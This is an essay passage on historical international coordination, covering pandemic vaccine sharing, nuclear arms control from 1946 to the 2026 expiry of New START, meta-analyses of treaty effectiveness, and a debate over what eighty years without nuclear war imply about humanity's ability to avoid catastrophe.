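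Countries have good reason to argue about exchanging samples for vaccines. A country hands over its samples at the start of an outbreak and has to trust that vaccines will follow months later, when every rich government will be under pressure to keep them. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it feared it would be unable to afford the vaccines that foreign companies made from them. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from the region. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, rich landowners also struggled to make a believable promise, and they solved the problem by giving the poor a vote. The nearest equivalent for vaccines is a contract that companies sign in advance.

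The United States will not be part of the bargain. Trump gave notice on his first day back in office that the country would leave the WHO. It stopped taking part in the negotiations and completed its withdrawal on 22 January 2026, with about $260 million in dues unpaid. It also rejected more modest changes to the WHO's existing emergency rules, which took effect for most other countries in September 2025. American companies could still join the sharing scheme voluntarily. But two of the most successful COVID-19 vaccines came from American companies, and the US government, which pressed hardest in 2020 to get doses for its own citizens, would be free to do so again. The Pandemic Agreement has no penalty comparable to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, which made it expensive for a country to stay outside.

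## Nuclear weapons

Once the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough missiles to destroy the other, neither could hope to protect itself alone, as a rich country might hope to do in a pandemic with its own laboratories. Their leaders had a stronger personal reason to cooperate than any banker or health minister, but each side also distrusted the other and wanted the better weapons. They eventually agreed on a lot, but mostly after they had built the arsenals that early agreement was supposed to prevent.

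### The Baruch Plan

Some people saw the danger before the bomb existed. The physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 about a coming arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how ideas for international control that would normally have seemed naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima.

The most detailed scheme came in March 1946 from a State Department committee advised by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory. Under it, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and be the only body allowed to do anything that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no single country would have them all if the scheme collapsed.

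Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version to the UN that June, calling it a choice between "the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). Baruch was a financier whom President Truman had picked largely because Congress liked him. Under his version, violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to block the punishment.

The main difficulty was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end, and could keep making them in the meantime. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, both unknown to the Americans. Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

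Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse. All bombs, which only the United States had, would be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Under either plan, one side would have been exposed before the other had given up much. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have given it a list of Soviet targets. If Stalin had thought there was a 60% chance that the Americans would complete the last stage of Baruch's plan, he would have seen a 40% chance of ending up with no bomb and his secrets known to a rival that could still attack. That fear had some basis, since several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. The Americans had too few troops to defend Western Europe without the bomb,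 and had recently discovered Soviet spies in their atomic programme.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. By then both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and doubt that better diplomacy would have prevented it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

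Historians know much less about Soviet thinking in these years than about American thinking, but neither Truman nor Stalin seems to have feared for his own life. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and Stalin thought a larger army could make up for them until he had bombs of his own. The failure is therefore weaker evidence about self-preservation than it might seem, because the danger that could have killed both leaders was still some years away. By 1959 there were more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

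### Thirteen days in October 1962

In 1959 the United States agreed to station fifteen nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Turkey, according to Chang and Kornbluh (1998). Three years later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to make up for having far fewer missiles that could reach the United States. The main decisions that followed were these:

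- **16 October.** President Kennedy learned of the missiles from photographs taken by a spy plane. Many of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites. He kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued.
- **22 October.** Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. Two days later, Soviet ships carrying weapons had stopped or turned back.
- **26 October.** Khrushchev hinted in a private letter that he would remove the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba.
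- **27 October.** In a second, public letter, Khrushchev also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Soviet troops shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier favoured bombing the missile battery responsible if that happened, but he held back.
- **That evening.** Kennedy formally accepted the terms of the first letter. He sent his brother Robert, the Attorney General, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would go too.
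- **28 October.** Khrushchev announced that he was withdrawing the missiles from Cuba.

The National Security Archive has collected the conflicting accounts of the evening meeting. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that Robert Kennedy saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles from Turkey but needed four or five months. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy also said that the president could say nothing in public, because a concession made under threat would tear apart NATO. In Robert Kennedy's 1969 memoir, he refuses any bargain. Theodore Sorensen, who edited the memoir after Kennedy's death, admitted in 1989 that he had removed a "very explicit" reference to the deal.

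Kennedy's circle carefully guarded the secret understanding about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, recalled that none of the nine people who knew ever told anyone else. When Khrushchev put the understanding in a letter, Robert Kennedy gave the letter back, Dobrynin told Moscow three days after their meeting (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, 1962). Turkey's defence minister later warned that removing the missiles would damage confidence in the United States (Burr and Nuti, *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*). The United States removed the missiles in April 1963.

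No court could enforce this promise, but each side could respond if the other broke the deal. The promise was void if Moscow disclosed it, and Moscow had every reason to disclose it if Washington broke it. The secrecy also let Kennedy make a concession that many Americans would have condemned. Khrushchev suffered more from it, since he seemed to have simply backed down, and his colleagues removed him two years later, partly because of Cuba. For a quarter of a century, the public record suggested that firmness alone had won, which was a dangerous lesson for later presidents.

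It is unclear how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to war. Bernstein notes in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that the documents don't settle what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had held firm. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the UN to propose the missile trade publicly, so he may have been willing to concede more. Sorensen reported that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, while Bundy, who had sat in the same meetings as Kennedy, later thought the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as large as one in a hundred.

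Kennedy and Khrushchev contained the Cuban missile crisis well, but they had done a poor job of preventing it. Khrushchev had gambled that he could hide the missiles until they were ready, and Kennedy had let the Jupiter missiles in Turkey become operational after he took office. They then made a bargain that two men could settle through one ambassador in a single evening, which isn't possible for a climate treaty or a vaccine-sharing scheme.

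### The agreements that followed

American officials needed about twelve hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's letter of 26 October. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". UNC's *Cuban Missile Crisis* traces this agreement to such delays. Larger agreements followed over the next 25 years.

| Agreement | What it restricted | How each side could check | Nuclear warheads in the world |
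|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | All tests except those underground | Instruments far from the test site | About 33,000 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of weapons to more countries | International inspectors at civilian nuclear plants | About 39,000 |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile launchers, and defences against missiles | Satellites | About 41,000 |
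| INF Treaty, 1987 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at missile bases and factories | Nearly 70,000 |

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,200 by early 2025, including retired warheads waiting to be taken apart.

The early agreements mostly did not limit what the two sides most wanted to keep. In the test ban talks, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check that small earthquakes were not secret underground tests, and Khrushchev offered three at most. The two sides therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, and both carried out more tests after it than before.

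SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years but didn't limit warheads. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could fit each with three and have 3,000 warheads without breaking the agreement, and both sides added many warheads this way. The campaign group ControlAI concedes in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements didn't really reduce arsenals, but says they prepared the way for treaties that did.

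The ABM Treaty was bolder because the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to stay almost defenceless against the other's missiles, with only two defended sites, later cut to one. A shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a surprise attack, so building one could make striking first more tempting.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later, only nine have them. Ladish counts this as a real success for coordination in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*. But the treaty was easy for the superpowers to support, because countries without nuclear weapons made most of the sacrifice. American promises to defend allies such as West Germany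 and Japan probably did as much as the treaty to keep them from building their own weapons.

The INF Treaty was the first to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, 2,692 of them by 1991, and the first to let the United States and the Soviet Union send inspectors into each other's bases. A year before the treaty, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Reagan's plans for missile defence, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

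Much of the later reduction came as the Cold War ended, and some of it happened without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he was withdrawing most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither side could check everything the other did, but by then neither much feared an attack.

### Why they could agree

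The United States and the Soviet Union owned nearly all the weapons, so an agreement could be significant even if only those two signed it. Satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission. The Cuban missile crisis also helped, since the hotline and the partial test ban were both agreed within ten months of it.

Leaders also needed agreements they could defend at home. Radioactive fallout from tests had contaminated milk, so the test ban offered American parents a benefit they could understand, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 to 5, when few people could accuse him of being soft on communism. Jimmy Carter signed the second SALT treaty in 1979, but gave up on getting it through the Senate after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

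SALT I came ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, when relations were fairly calm, so fear explains it less well than it seems to. The rough equality of the two arsenals may be a better explanation. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal power among the few changes that might have rescued the talks of 1946. A hidden stock of ten bombs could decide a war when one country has 20 and the other has none, but even a hundred hidden bombs hardly matter when each has 10,000, so inspections can be much less strict. Agreements therefore became easier to check as the arsenals grew, which is a reason to expect rivals to agree late.

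### Near misses

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Robert Kennedy wrote that the president covered his mouth with his hand when he heard about such depth charges, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010). The president did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. One Soviet officer on board later said that the exhausted captain had ordered the crew to ready it, and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners doubted that the captain gave that order. It is better established that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that the president's advisers knew nothing about when they discussed invading.

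In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack. Somebody had fed a training exercise into the live system, and officers who checked the satellites and radars found nothing. On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered it. In November 1983 some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

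The danger of a false alarm depends a lot on when it comes. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and never misses a real attack. If officers believe the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, an alarm has about a 0.4% chance of being real. If they believe it is 1 in 1,000 because the country is in a crisis, the same alarm has about a 27% chance of being real. The 1979 false alarm was probably much less dangerous than it sounds, but it could have been disastrous on 27 October 1962. The 1983 false alarm was more dangerous than the 1979 one because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier and relations with the United States were very bad.

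Stories about near misses also become more dramatic with retelling. In one famous version of the 1979 alarm, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to tell him that 2,200 missiles were coming. But the November alarm happened mid-morning in Washington, so if the call took place, it was probably during another false alarm in June 1980. Petrov is often described as the man who saved the world, though he could not launch anything, and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from radar. American intelligence advisers concluded in 1990 that Able Archer might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger, but the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never expected an attack.

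### Ellsberg's evidence

Before he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971, Daniel Ellsberg worked on American nuclear war plans. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he recalled an official estimate from 1961 that an American attack would kill about 600 million people, including many in neutral and allied countries. The plan called for bombing China even if only the Soviet Union was at war with the United States. He also discovered that President Eisenhower had authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own if they lost contact with Washington.

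Ellsberg campaigned against nuclear weapons, and parts of his book rest on memories more than fifty years old because he lost his copies of the documents in a storm. But the government has since declassified papers that confirm the delegated authority and the plan to bomb China. The evidence that leaders approved reckless plans is therefore better than the evidence about how close any particular scare came to war.

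Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, presents the disagreement over such evidence as a dialogue in *How good is humanity at coordination?* His optimist distrusts dramatic stories and prefers questions that people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons countries would use in war over the next fifty years. The answer was none, so most pessimists would have lost that bet. Shlegeris replies that he would have won nearly all the others, such as whether somebody would build a doomsday machine. The optimist answers that Shlegeris would have lost the only bet that mattered. One reader who sided with the optimist thought some unknown filter probably stops reckless behaviour from turning into disaster.

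Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different things. The reckless plans show how badly leaders prevent danger when it doesn't seem imminent, while the outcome is better evidence of how they and their officers behaved when it did. But because nobody can identify the filter, nobody can tell whether it still works, so it offers little reassurance.

### Bunkers and the "dead hand"

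The American and Soviet governments both built shelters for their leaders. The one for Congress was under a hotel in West Virginia and stayed secret until 1992. Shelters could have made leaders less afraid of war, but nothing in the record of October 1962 suggests that they had this effect on Kennedy or Khrushchev. The shelters also made less difference than planners had hoped, because the leaders' families and friends would mostly have been outside. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly returned his shelter pass when he learned that his wife could not come.

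American planners worried that Soviet leaders might feel safe underground. In 1980 President Carter signed a directive that put more emphasis on targeting the Soviet leadership and its command posts, partly so that those leaders could not expect to survive a war. Anyone relying on leaders' self-preservation would want the threat to be personal, but this one also gave Soviet leaders reason to fear that a surprise attack would kill them before they could respond.

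The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which became operational in 1985. Accounts by Soviet officers and designers differ in detail, but it seems to have worked roughly as follows. In a crisis, leaders could switch the system on. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

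Shlegeris counts the dead hand, known as Perimeter, among the "clearly terrible and risky things" that people did. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it, argued that it made war less likely because a leader who saw a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true. That is a reasonable defence of the system but not of keeping it secret, since it can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists.

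### Coordination, deterrence or luck

Deterrence may have prevented nuclear war without any agreement. Suppose a leader rates being struck first as a loss of 100 and striking first as a loss of 90, because the enemy's submarines would survive and hit back. If he thinks there is a chance p that the enemy is about to attack, his expected loss from waiting is 100p, so he should strike only if p is above 90%. Below that, he has reason to wait even if he distrusts the enemy and cares only about himself.

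Suppose accurate missiles and a good shield would cut the loss from striking first to 30. He should then strike as soon as p is above 30%, and his enemy, who knows this, has reason to strike even earlier. Peace is still possible but much more fragile, as in any coordination game where the players have lost confidence in each other. Deterrence was the main reason for peace, but coordination made deterrence safer. The ABM Treaty helped to keep the loss from striking first high, and the hotline gave leaders a way to bring p down in a crisis.

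Nuclear deterrence can't explain why the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union before 1949, when no other country could have retaliated in kind. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to a public tired of war and officials who disliked the idea of starting one. They also think American overconfidence helped, because officials who wrongly believed the Soviet bomb was many years off saw no need to hurry.

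Luck must have played some part later, too, because deterrence works only on people who know what is happening and can control their own forces. On 27 October 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid war, but a submarine captain whom neither could reach had to guess whether war had already begun. There is a statistical dispute over how much the decades of survival can tell us about the size of that risk.

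Leaders avoided starting a nuclear war, which would plainly have been suicidal, and signed agreements that required them to give up little. They also kept tens of thousands of weapons ready, with warning systems that sometimes failed, because each side thought disarming first would be more dangerous. This record does not support the view that leaders facing a shared danger will do whatever is needed to remove it.

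### After New START

The treaties have since ended. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and President Trump withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. That left New START, signed in 2010, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on 700 missiles and bombers.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same and avoided upsetting the balance,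 such as by building up its missile defences. Trump called the idea good but never formally replied, Fakti's *Reuters* (2026) reports.

The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said both sides agreed that talks should start quickly. American officials met Russian and Chinese officials separately in Geneva later that month. But in late September, Putin's spokesman complained that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

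On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. The quoted sentence alone is little guide to what its signatories will do. Reagan and Gorbachev used it in 1985, two years before the INF Treaty, but five nuclear powers, including Russia, also repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use.

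A return to nuclear testing is another worry. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said this did not mean nuclear explosions. Putin has said Russia would test only if the United States did so first. In February 2026 American officials accused China of testing in secret, which China denies (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). The United States should be the country most eager to avoid new tests, because it has already carried out more than 1,000 and China only 45, so China would have much more to learn from them.

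The larger obstacle is that there are now three main nuclear powers. China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and has more than 600 now. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in early 2025 that Russia had about 5,500 and the United States about 5,200, including retired ones. The United States wants China in any new treaty, but China refuses because its arsenal is so much smaller, although Xi called in Shenzhen for an eventual world without nuclear weapons. Russia wants to count British and French weapons as well.

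Equal limits worked for the United States and Russia, but they may not satisfy all three countries if China is included. If each country had 1,550 deployed warheads, the other two would have 3,100 between them. An American president might want enough to match Russia and China together, but the three countries cannot all have as many warheads as the other two combined. They don't need equal arsenals to agree not to test nuclear weapons, or to warn each other before launching a missile. The United States and Russia took a small step of this kind on the day New START expired, when they agreed to restore the high-level military contacts they had suspended in 2021.

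## What can be inferred from many treaties and from dangers survived

People can cite the Montreal Protocol to show that governments can cooperate, or the London conference of 1933 to show that they can't. One way to avoid choosing cases to fit a conclusion is to look at many treaties, and governments have signed more than 250,000. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to find every statistical study of whether treaties between more than two countries had worked.

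A search of about 24,000 records found 224 studies of treaties' effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine in one analysis, and these covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Taken group by group, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable overall effect in the intended direction.

Some treaties may even have done harm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that adoption of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties to win diplomatic approval, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them. One of the largest benefits in the collection was a fall in child labour linked to a trade treaty, the General Agreement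 on Tariffs and Trade.

The researchers also compared four ways of holding governments to their commitments: sharing information, monitoring, hearing complaints, and enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement seemed to help. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer governments negotiated them, and their effects looked larger around the time of signing than years later.

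### How far to trust the average

Negotiators would most like to use the finding about enforcement, but the evidence for it is thin. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental ones and none of the other 28. So outside trade and finance, the finding rests on two environmental treaties, which may have worked for other reasons. This sample can't show what penalties would do for a security treaty. It also gives no reason to dismiss inspections in arms control, because the review left out bilateral agreements such as SALT I and the INF Treaty.

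The method may also overstate how well trade treaties work compared with other treaties. To compare results as different as tonnes of pollution and rates of torture, the researchers converted them into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, and a small effect can score higher than a large one. A treaty estimated to cut pollution by 2%, with a standard error of half a percentage point, scores 4. One estimated to cut it by 30%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, scores only 1.5, too low to be statistically significant. Trade treaties may score higher partly because trade figures are plentiful and fairly precise, while figures on torture are scarce and imprecise.

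The researchers' published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed comparisons by policy area and by enforcement, so they did not choose these comparisons for their striking results.

Human rights treaties are especially hard to judge. Christopher Fariss argues in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017) that monitors have become stricter over the years, which hides real improvement. Suppose a government tortured 100 prisoners in 1985 and 60 in 2005, but monitors found half the cases in 1985 and 90% in 2005. Reported cases would rise from 50 to 54. After correcting for this, Fariss found that countries that had ratified the treaties treated people better.

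But even if he is right about the trend, the treaties may not have caused it. Chilton and Posner (2018) point out that rights were already improving long before governments negotiated these treaties, so whatever drove the earlier improvement may also have driven the later one. Governments also sign for different reasons. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that many countries adopt human rights treaties sincerely, while others ratify only to join an international organisation or quieten critics.

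The contrast between trade and human rights treaties is more informative than the overall average, because it fits what game theory predicts. It suggests that powerful people keep agreements when they gain from keeping them. A country that breaks a trade treaty can expect its partners to raise tariffs in return, which may be why formal penalties made no difference. Exporters also have influence at home and want the treaty to last. But a government cannot punish torture in another country by torturing its own citizens, and a human rights treaty asks some rulers to give up a method of staying in power.

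This finding gives some support for relying on powerful people's self-interest, but it is weak evidence about self-preservation, since probably very few of the 53 treaties concern a danger that could kill the people who signed them. The finding is also discouraging for the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which was negotiated by well over a hundred governments and has no strong penalties.

### Bets that people could have made in 1945

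There are too few treaties on dangers that could kill leaders to average their results, and people often argue instead from the fact that the worst has not happened. Buck Shlegeris's dialogue *How good is humanity at coordination?* is about how much weight this fact deserves, given how reckless people were along the way. Shlegeris and the optimist in the dialogue each think their own view would have predicted events better.

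Shlegeris says he might have put the chance of no nuclear use at 30%. He thinks the optimist would have given about 5% to various reckless acts to which he himself would have given 30%. If the optimist had given 90% to no nuclear use, the peaceful outcome would favour the optimist by three to one (90 to 30), while each reckless act that happened would favour Shlegeris by six to one (30 to 5). A single reckless act, such as building a doomsday machine, would then count for more than eight decades without nuclear war.

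However, Shlegeris chose his reckless acts after learning which ones had happened. Each reckless act that did not happen favours the optimist by 95 to 70, so about six of them cancel out one that did. There are many such acts. For example, as far as anyone knows, no country has kept nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1959 the Soviet Union went back on a promise to give China a sample bomb. A fair comparison would need a list of bets that both men had agreed on in 1945.

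David Manheim, who commented on the dialogue, thought Shlegeris would have lost quite a few of those bets. Governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the SALT treaties and set up international inspections. South Africa and several former Soviet republics gave up nuclear weapons, and Libya gave up its programme to build them. Someone who bet every year that governments would take no such step would have won in many years, but not all.

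The optimist makes another good point, which Shlegeris accepts. Pessimists of the time, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, seem to have thought peace very unlikely without some radical change, so a 30% chance of peace may be what Shlegeris would like to think he would have said. If he would really have said 5%, the peaceful outcome favours the optimist by 18 to one, and the evidence from a single reckless act no longer outweighs it.

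Their most important disagreement is about whether people do better when more is at stake. The optimist thinks they do, so poor responses to climate change don't worry him, because he expects it to make the world only a few per cent worse off. Shlegeris sees no sign that governments handled nuclear weapons better than smaller problems. One reader compared humanity, as the pessimist sees it, to a toddler who can't be more careful in a more dangerous room because he doesn't know what to avoid. The experiments give the optimist some support, since more groups reached the €120 target when the risk was higher, but the experimenters had told the students exactly what the risk was.

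This matters because the two camps reach very different conclusions about AI. In 2020 Shlegeris reported that people like the optimist put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% to 10%, while people like himself put it at 40% to 80%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who largely shares the optimist's views, replied that his own 10% was already pessimistic. If he had known only that some powerful new technology existed, he might have given it a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction by accident. Moving from there to 10% multiplies the odds by about 100, and reaching 50% would take another factor of ten. Shah suggested that his 10% already accounts for the kinds of stories people tell him about something going wrong.

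### What 81 years without nuclear war rule out

The optimist's best evidence, that no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, is weaker than it sounds. If the chance of nuclear use is the same every year, p, and one year doesn't affect the next, the chance of getting through 81 years without it is (1 − p)^81. That falls to 5% when p is about 3.6%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only annual chances higher than that.

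| Chance of nuclear use each year | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 2% | 19% | 87% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

A risk of 0.1% a year and a risk of 1% a year are both roughly consistent with the record. The record favours the lower estimate by only about two to one, yet nuclear use this century is unlikely under that estimate and more likely than not under the higher one. These figures are for any use of a nuclear weapon in war. A war that destroyed whole countries would be less likely, but the record contains even less information about how much less likely.

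The assumption of a constant risk is also wrong. Most of the danger probably came in a few crises, and we can learn little from a quiet year such as 1995 about how leaders would behave in the next crisis. If there have been ten serious crises since 1945 and all ended without nuclear use, we can rule out only a risk above about 26% per crisis.

The pessimists' evidence has a similar problem. If there had been ten near misses, each with an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all of them would have been about one in a thousand. Most near misses must therefore have been less dangerous than that, perhaps because several people had to make the same mistake before anyone launched a missile. Shah's "filter", the unknown factor that stops recklessness from turning into disaster, may simply be this need for several people to make the same mistake. He said he would think the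 filter much weaker if COVID-19 turned out to have come from a laboratory accident.

Vaniver, another reader, compared this to judging a poker player. One win is weak evidence that a player is skilled, because a lucky player can win too. People who call humanity good at coordination mean that it has a skill that will help it in future, not just that it has succeeded so far.

### When only survivors can look back

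A clean record could also be misleading because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to notice it. How much this selection effect matters depends partly on an unsettled philosophical question about what people can infer from their own existence.

In the comments on Shlegeris's dialogue, Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in which humanity is either fairly competent at handling dangerous technology or less competent, with a 50% chance of each. The example has 100 copies of the world under each hypothesis.

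| | Everyone survives | Only 5% survive | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent | 70 worlds | 20 worlds | 10 worlds |
| Less competent | 10 worlds | 20 worlds | 70 worlds |

We know that we live in a world where everyone survived. In each of the 20 worlds in the middle column, only 5% of people survive, so together those worlds hold as many living people as one undamaged world. In total, there are 71 worlds' worth of living people if humanity is more competent and 11 if it is less competent.

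One rule, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, has you suppose each hypothesis is true in turn and treat yourself as a random pick from the people who would then be alive. The share of people living in an undamaged world is 70 out of 71 (98.6%) if humanity is more competent and 10 out of 11 (90.9%) if it is less competent. You would expect to see an undamaged world either way, so seeing one raises your probability that humanity is more competent only from 50% to 52%.

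Under the other rule, the self-indication assumption, a person's existence is evidence for whichever hypothesis implies more people. If humanity is more competent, undamaged worlds contain seven times as many people, so the odds in favor of competence become seven to one, and belief in it rises to 87.5%. Someone who ignored selection effects would get the same answer by comparing a 70% chance of survival with a 10% chance.

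Finnveden doubted that the first rule was much use here, because its answer depends on whom you count. He had counted only people alive now. If you also include the roughly 110 billion people who lived in the past, and who existed whatever happened afterwards, the rule gives about 87%. Whether you count them seems to have no bearing on how competent today's governments are.

Shah replied more simply that most past dangers would have left plenty of survivors, who would have noticed the disaster. He thought a nuclear or biological disaster was much more likely to kill 10% of humanity than 90% or more, and no disaster caused by people has killed even 10%. (The Second World War killed about 2% by his figure, though 3% is probably closer.) If we change Finnveden's example so that every catastrophe spares 90% of people, but keep the same chances of escaping catastrophe altogether, the first rule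 also gives about 87%.

Shah's argument seems right for nuclear war, which even at its worst would probably leave many millions of people alive. Selection effects therefore give pessimists little reason to ignore the record since 1945. But as Shah accepted, his argument is much weaker if most dangers are all-or-nothing. People can then have a record only of survivable dangers, and leaders who handle those well may still fail at one that would kill everyone.

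Shah also applied his optimism mainly to accidents, because nearly everyone wants to prevent them, whereas some people may want a war. His optimism therefore doesn't extend to much of what worries people about rival governments. Even MacAskill expects most of the remaining risk to come from wartime or something like it.

### Averted disasters are easy to forget

The historical record makes people look too good at avoiding catastrophes because it omits those that left no witnesses, but it also hides some of their successes. Sandberg, in *Pandemic ethics*, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, explains that when people prevent a disaster, the danger looks small afterwards and the effort excessive. His example is the millennium bug, which many people now remember as a hoax. The bug did cause American spy satellites to stop working, equipment at Japanese nuclear plants to malfunction, and more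 than 150 pregnant women to get incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome.

Suppose leaders face ten dangers, deal with six and fail at four. People remember all four failures but only two of the successes, such as smallpox and the ozone layer, because nothing happened in the other four. The success rate then looks like 33% instead of 60%. Muehlhauser's examples of elite failure, such as the Iraq War, are all famous because they went badly.

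But it would be just as misleading to count every quiet outcome as a hidden success. Sandberg himself mentions the old joke about a man who scatters paper in the street to keep tigers away and takes their absence as proof that it works. To tell prevention from false alarm, we need cases where people did less. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less about the millennium bug than the United States and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some American spending was unnecessary. Some of it may still have been needed, because those countries relied less on old computers and could use fixes that others had paid for.

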